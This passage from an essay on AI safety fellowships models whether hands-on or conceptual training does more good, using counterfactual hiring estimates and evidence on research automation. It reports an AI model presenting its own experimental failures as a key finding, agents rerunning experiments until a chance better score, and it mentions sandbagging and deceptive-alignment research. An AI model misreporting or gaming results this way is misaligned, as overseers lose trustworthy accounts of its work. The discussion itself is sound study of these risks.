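Another way to estimate k is to compare the sizes of the two fields. A participant in the 2026 discussion illustrated this with made-up numbers: 10,000 capabilities researchers, 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme that adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which looks like progress even though half of the alumni went into capabilities. On this view, a programme helps as long as it sends fewer than ten people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety, so k = 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1.

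The argument has the strange consequence that a programme sending 100 people into safety and 900 into capabilities would count as a success, because it would improve the ratio slightly, to 9.9 to 1.

Whether the ratio is the right measure depends on whether more people can speed up safety work. Suppose that building a dangerous system takes 100,000 years of researchers' time and making it safe takes 10,000. With the original numbers of researchers, each job takes ten years. Adding 500 people to each side changes that:

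| | Original staff | 500 more on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system | 10 years | 9.5 years |
| Making it safe, if people can divide up all the work | 10 years | 6.7 years |
| Making it safe, if one step takes ten years however many people help | 10 years | 10 years |

If people can divide up the work, safety work now finishes almost three years early, and the ratio argument is right. If one step can't be hurried, safety work finishes about six months too late, and the programme has done harm despite improving the ratio. A treaty might be such a step, or a theoretical idea that has to wait for an earlier one. MATS acknowledged something close to this in 2023, when it said that slow, careful research would make sense given plenty of time, but that it was trying to get as many people working in parallel as was prudent because it expected advanced AI fairly soon.

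The table overstates how much new staff would speed up capabilities work, because researchers compete for the same computing power. If adding 10% more researchers sped up progress by only 3%, adding 500 would bring the dangerous system forward by about two months. No fellowship has sent close to 500 people into capabilities work. If a tenth of MATS's 631 participants had gone into it, they would bring the system forward by about a week under the same assumptions.

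A few people could have a far larger effect than this. One participant in the discussion attributed the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk, and so thought those efforts had probably done much more harm than good. Others replied that anyone who blames the movement for the labs should also credit it with the public concern and safety research it produced. They also expected future programmes to speed up AI much less than past ones may have done, because so much money now comes from people with no interest in safety. That seems right for ordinary alumni, but not for a fellow who goes on to found the next big lab.

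### Habryka's test

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks some training programmes are predictably very good for the world and others predictably very bad, though he doesn't estimate k. As a rough test, he considers a programme bad if it mostly moves people into places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and good if it puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, and to get it right.

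The formula S − kC counts a safety researcher at a frontier lab as a gain, but by this test that may be a mistake. Suppose that half of the hands-on programme's 80 safety alumni work at frontier labs, along with a quarter of the conceptual programme's 40. If the alumni at labs count as zero, the programmes tie at k = 1.25. If they count as capabilities hires, the programmes score 40 − 50k and 30 − 12k and tie at about k = 0.26, only slightly above the top of MATS's 2023 range.

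Two people could agree about how harmful a capabilities hire is and still disagree about the curriculum, because one of them thinks that a safety job at Anthropic also does harm. In support of that view, an employer can reassign its staff, set their projects and pay them in shares. But some safety measures, such as the probes that screen requests to Claude and Gemini, only work if somebody inside the company builds them.

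### People who would have gone anyway

The comparison should count only the difference a fellowship makes to what alumni do. So far it has counted everything they do, although some would have taken capabilities jobs without a fellowship and others would have found their own way into safety. The figures below for what alumni would have done without a fellowship are invented, like the earlier ones.

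| | In safety | In capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on alumni | 80 | 10 |
| The same people without the programme | 30 | 20 |
| Conceptual alumni | 40 | 2 |
| The same people without the programme | 10 | 5 |

The hands-on programme has added 50 people to safety and kept ten out of capabilities, so its net value is 50 + 10k. The conceptual programme's net value is 30 + 3k. The hands-on programme is now better at every value of k, and its advantage grows as capabilities work becomes more harmful, because it keeps more people out of that work.

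This depends on how many of the hands-on alumni would have gone into capabilities without the programme. If 4 would have, rather than 20, the hands-on programme has added 6 people to capabilities, and the two programmes tie at k = 2.2.

MATS believes the higher figure is closer to the truth. Its median participant in 2023 was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% of participants were undergraduates. Someone halfway through a machine-learning doctorate is likely to work on AI with or without a fellowship. But many AI jobs don't advance the most capable models, and a fellowship in Berkeley might make someone who would have worked on medical imaging a candidate for a frontier lab.

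Employers would also have hired somebody else if they hadn't hired the alumnus. If a pretraining team takes a MATS alumnus over an almost equally good applicant, the alumnus adds very little. The same is true of safety jobs that attract many strong applicants, so replaceability reduces both S and C. It affects a new research agenda less, because nobody else may have had the idea. This difference is one of the better arguments for a high v.

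### What conceptual teaching would cost

A conceptual programme would place fewer people in safety jobs, because few employers hire for conceptual research. The shortage of mentors would also limit its size. MATS had 100 mentors for 120 fellows in summer 2026. At that ratio, a conceptual cohort of the same size would need 100 people able to supervise the research, while Dovetail has two leaders.

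Feedback is slow too, which affects whether people stay as well as how much they learn. Neel Nanda, who now does interpretability research at Google DeepMind, started with three internships. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* quotes Nanda describing the first, on safety theory at an Oxford institute, as "kind of useless impact wise". The second, on experiments at DeepMind, didn't achieve much either, but it taught real skills and made a career in AI safety seem possible. Nanda had nearly taken a job in finance instead. This is one person's experience, and a better theory internship might have worked. But a newcomer who spends a few weeks training a model, even badly, learns what the job is like, while someone who spends them working on a definition may still not know if they are any good at it.

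A correct theory can also fail to describe any real system. The off-switch result assumes an agent that wants whatever the human wants, and the algebra can't show whether a language model resembles such an agent. A fellow without hands-on training would have to wait for someone else to test that.

### Has theory had its chance?

Kidd, of MATS, doubts that a safety programme can avoid helping capabilities by changing what it teaches. If all safety work is capabilities work, conceptual findings will also help companies as soon as they are useful. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, the only exception Kidd could think of was a completely trustworthy group with enormous resources that worked in secret until it deployed its system.

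Kidd also thinks the last 10 to 20 years have shown that mathematics and theory are not enough without experiments. Much of today's safety research had to wait for better models. For example, researchers could test debate, in which models argue opposing sides for a judge, only once models could argue well. Research on AI control also needed capable models. Kidd was undecided about whether inventing RLHF had been a mistake, but thought somebody else would soon have invented it. A delay of a year or two would have gained little, because so few people worked on safety then.

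One weakness in this argument is that safety findings differ enormously in how much they help companies. A method for training models without human labels can be used directly in the next training run. A proof that an overconfident agent will ignore its off switch is much less useful to a product team, though an engineer might eventually find a use for it. Even if all safety work is capabilities work, this difference is a good reason to prefer the proof.

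Theory's poor record is also weak evidence against it, because few people tried it and they had no capable models to test their ideas on. Hands-on research hasn't solved the problem either. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both shifted their focus away from fully explaining neural networks.

The best reply is that the experiments may find techniques that keep today's models in line but stop working on models much more capable than the people supervising them. A supervisor can reject a bad plan only if they can tell that it is bad. One participant in the 2026 discussion worried that progress on the easier problem of controlling today's models could be harmful, because each success lets companies deploy something stronger while the harder problem of working out what to ask of a system far cleverer than us gets little attention. If that is right, someone has to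 work on the harder problem before the experiments are possible.

This is consistent with Kidd's view that theory and experiments depend on each other. It suggests that the field may need more theorists, but it doesn't establish that a typical fellowship should stop teaching people to train models.

### What automation changes

AI agents already do part of the work that bootcamps teach. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have a fully fledged automated AI researcher by March 2028.

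Models are weaker at judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans.

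*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives a good example from an earlier round of the tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Catching a mistake like that takes both research judgement and experience of running evaluations. Someone who had built a few would probably look at the empty answers and check the limit, while a philosopher who had never run one might accept the finding. So weak judgement in AI models is a reason both to teach judgement and to keep some of the practical exercises.

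AI agents also struggle with harder practical work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the published method's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by reusing known methods. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Newer models that seemed to remember the paper still couldn't match its result, which suggests that implementing a good idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one.

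OpenAI also measured uneven performance in its own agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Expert engineering is therefore still scarce, but a five-week course mostly teaches the simpler work that agents do best.

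Conceptual research is no safer from automation. AI now proves major theorems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A fellow who spends ten weeks learning to prove statements that someone else chose is practising something AI already does extremely well. In the off-switch exercise, a model could do all the algebra in seconds, leaving the fellow to choose the definition and question the assumptions.

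Automation therefore favours people who can choose a question and check an answer, whether they work with code or proofs. This could change the comparison a lot. Suppose AI agents halve the value of hands-on alumni in both kinds of job but don't affect the value of conceptual alumni. The hands-on programme is then worth 40 − 5k and the conceptual one 40 − 2k, so they tie at k = 0. If AI also halves the value of conceptual alumni, because proofs have become easy to produce, the programmes tie at k = 5 again.

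It is hard to plan a curriculum around what models can't do yet. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The leading models averaged 65% in Epoch's October tests, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November. If the two rounds are comparable, students who started learning research taste in October were competing with a better model before their course ended.

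The other problem is time. Someone who starts a fellowship in January 2027 will have had 14 months by OpenAI's target date. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one participant guessed that half the people who start AI safety work in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research. Another disagreed, saying that newcomers can use those systems to fill gaps in their knowledge. Conceptual researchers usually take longer to produce anything useful, so a short deadline hurts them more.

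Kidd gave a reason to train conceptual fellows anyway. AI might compress decades of slow research into a short period, but people have to develop the plan far enough to hand it over. On that view, a fellow would only need to state the problem clearly enough for AI to work on it and for people to tell whether the answer was right, even if the theory itself wasn't finished by 2028.

### Choosing people for their motives

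A programme can also try to reduce the number of fellows who go into capabilities work without changing what it teaches. In 2023 MATS found applicants through word of mouth, AI safety job boards and forums. It required them to know the content of an introductory AI safety course and asked difficult questions about the subject on its application form. These steps, along with the low pay, put off people who mainly wanted the programme on their CV.

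How strict the selection should be depends on k. Halving the hands-on programme's capabilities hires from ten to five is worth 5 × k safety hires. At k = 0.1, that is half a safety hire, so stricter selection is a mistake if the programme loses even one good safety researcher as a result. At k = 5, it is 25 safety hires, so stricter selection would be worthwhile even if the programme lost 24.

Selection is also easy to get wrong. Applicants can learn which answers get people into a safety programme, and sincere ones can change their minds after a year of short grants. Low pay turns away people with debts or children, whatever their motives. A programme could avoid some of this by paying well and asking referees what the applicant had already given up to work on safety, though asking referees would favour people who already know someone in the field.

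### Choosing projects that products can't use

Programmes can also be selective about projects. MATS required its 2023 fellows to write a research plan that named the threat they were addressing and explained how the project would help. Programmes could easily add a question about who else would want the results. For *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the paper that Joseph Miller objected to, the answer would have been anyone who trains a model. A fellow testing whether a model secretly does worse work on safety research could name far fewer interested product teams.

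This mainly limits the spread of findings. The fellow running the sabotage test still learns to fine-tune models and build agents, and can take those skills to any employer, so C would hardly change. The programme would also lose some good projects. The probes that Anthropic and Google use to block dangerous requests are useful because they work in a product.

Fellows could do much of this research without a frontier lab's models. Kidd pointed out that people using open models a step behind the best keep producing excellent interpretability papers. But research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one needs new data as models improve.

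### Adding theory to a practical course

A practical course could have participants test a theory on a real model. The off-switch exercise would work well for this. Participants would build an agent that decides customer refunds and can either pay at once or ask a staff member, who is wrong 10% of the time. They would then vary the evidence so that paying is right in 60%, 80% or 95% of cases.

If asking has no downside, and a wrong payment is as bad as a right one is good, then under the theory the agent should ask at 60% and 80%, and pay at 95%. If it also pays at 80%, it may be overconfident, or it may put finishing the task ahead of what the company wants. Participants could have the agent report its confidence before each decision. If it reports 95% when it is right 80% of the time, it is overconfident. If it reports 80% and pays anyway, the problem may be its goal, or it may not have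 weighed up the alternatives. Participants would have to decide what further test could distinguish those two explanations.

The exercise uses the same tools as ARENA's evaluations week, and participants would also have to argue about definitions. Finding time for it would be hard because the course already has more material than anyone can finish. The course could assign some of the basic evaluations exercises as preparation at home, since participants thought that week's material was the quickest to learn alone. Cutting reinforcement learning would be a bigger loss to them, since they thought it would take longest to learn alone.

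Marius Hobbhahn's career shows why the combination is valuable. Hobbhahn had trained in machine learning before joining MATS in early 2023. While at MATS, Hobbhahn concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals, and that nobody was building evaluations for it. Reaching that conclusion was conceptual work, but it needed someone who knew what an evaluation could measure. The conclusion led to Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn says definitely wouldn't exist without MATS.

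### Placing alumni outside the labs

Habryka's test suggests changing where alumni go while keeping the lessons the same. A programme could invite fewer mentors from frontier labs and more from universities, governments and non-profits, and help its fellows start organisations. If this gave the hands-on programme 70 safety alumni and 4 in capabilities, instead of 80 and 10, the change would be worthwhile on the simple formula only if k is above 1.7. For someone who thinks that safety staff at labs do no good, it could be worthwhile even at k = 0, because the 70 would include far more people working outside the labs than the 80 did.

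There have to be enough safety organisations to hire the people these programmes train. *AI safety undervalues founders* attributes some of the shortage to funders, who have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. An influential 2022 memo had warned that growing too fast would lower the field's quality. Meanwhile, frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If safety organisations stay small while the programmes keep growing, those companies will hire many of the programmes' graduates.

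Leaving the labs has drawbacks too. Alumni outside them can't put a safeguard into Claude or ChatGPT, and usually can't study a model before its release. They also depend on donors. One participant in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected AI safety to receive much more money soon from people who made their fortunes at Anthropic. That money could fund many jobs outside the labs, but the organisations offering them would then have a reason to want Anthropic's shares to do well.
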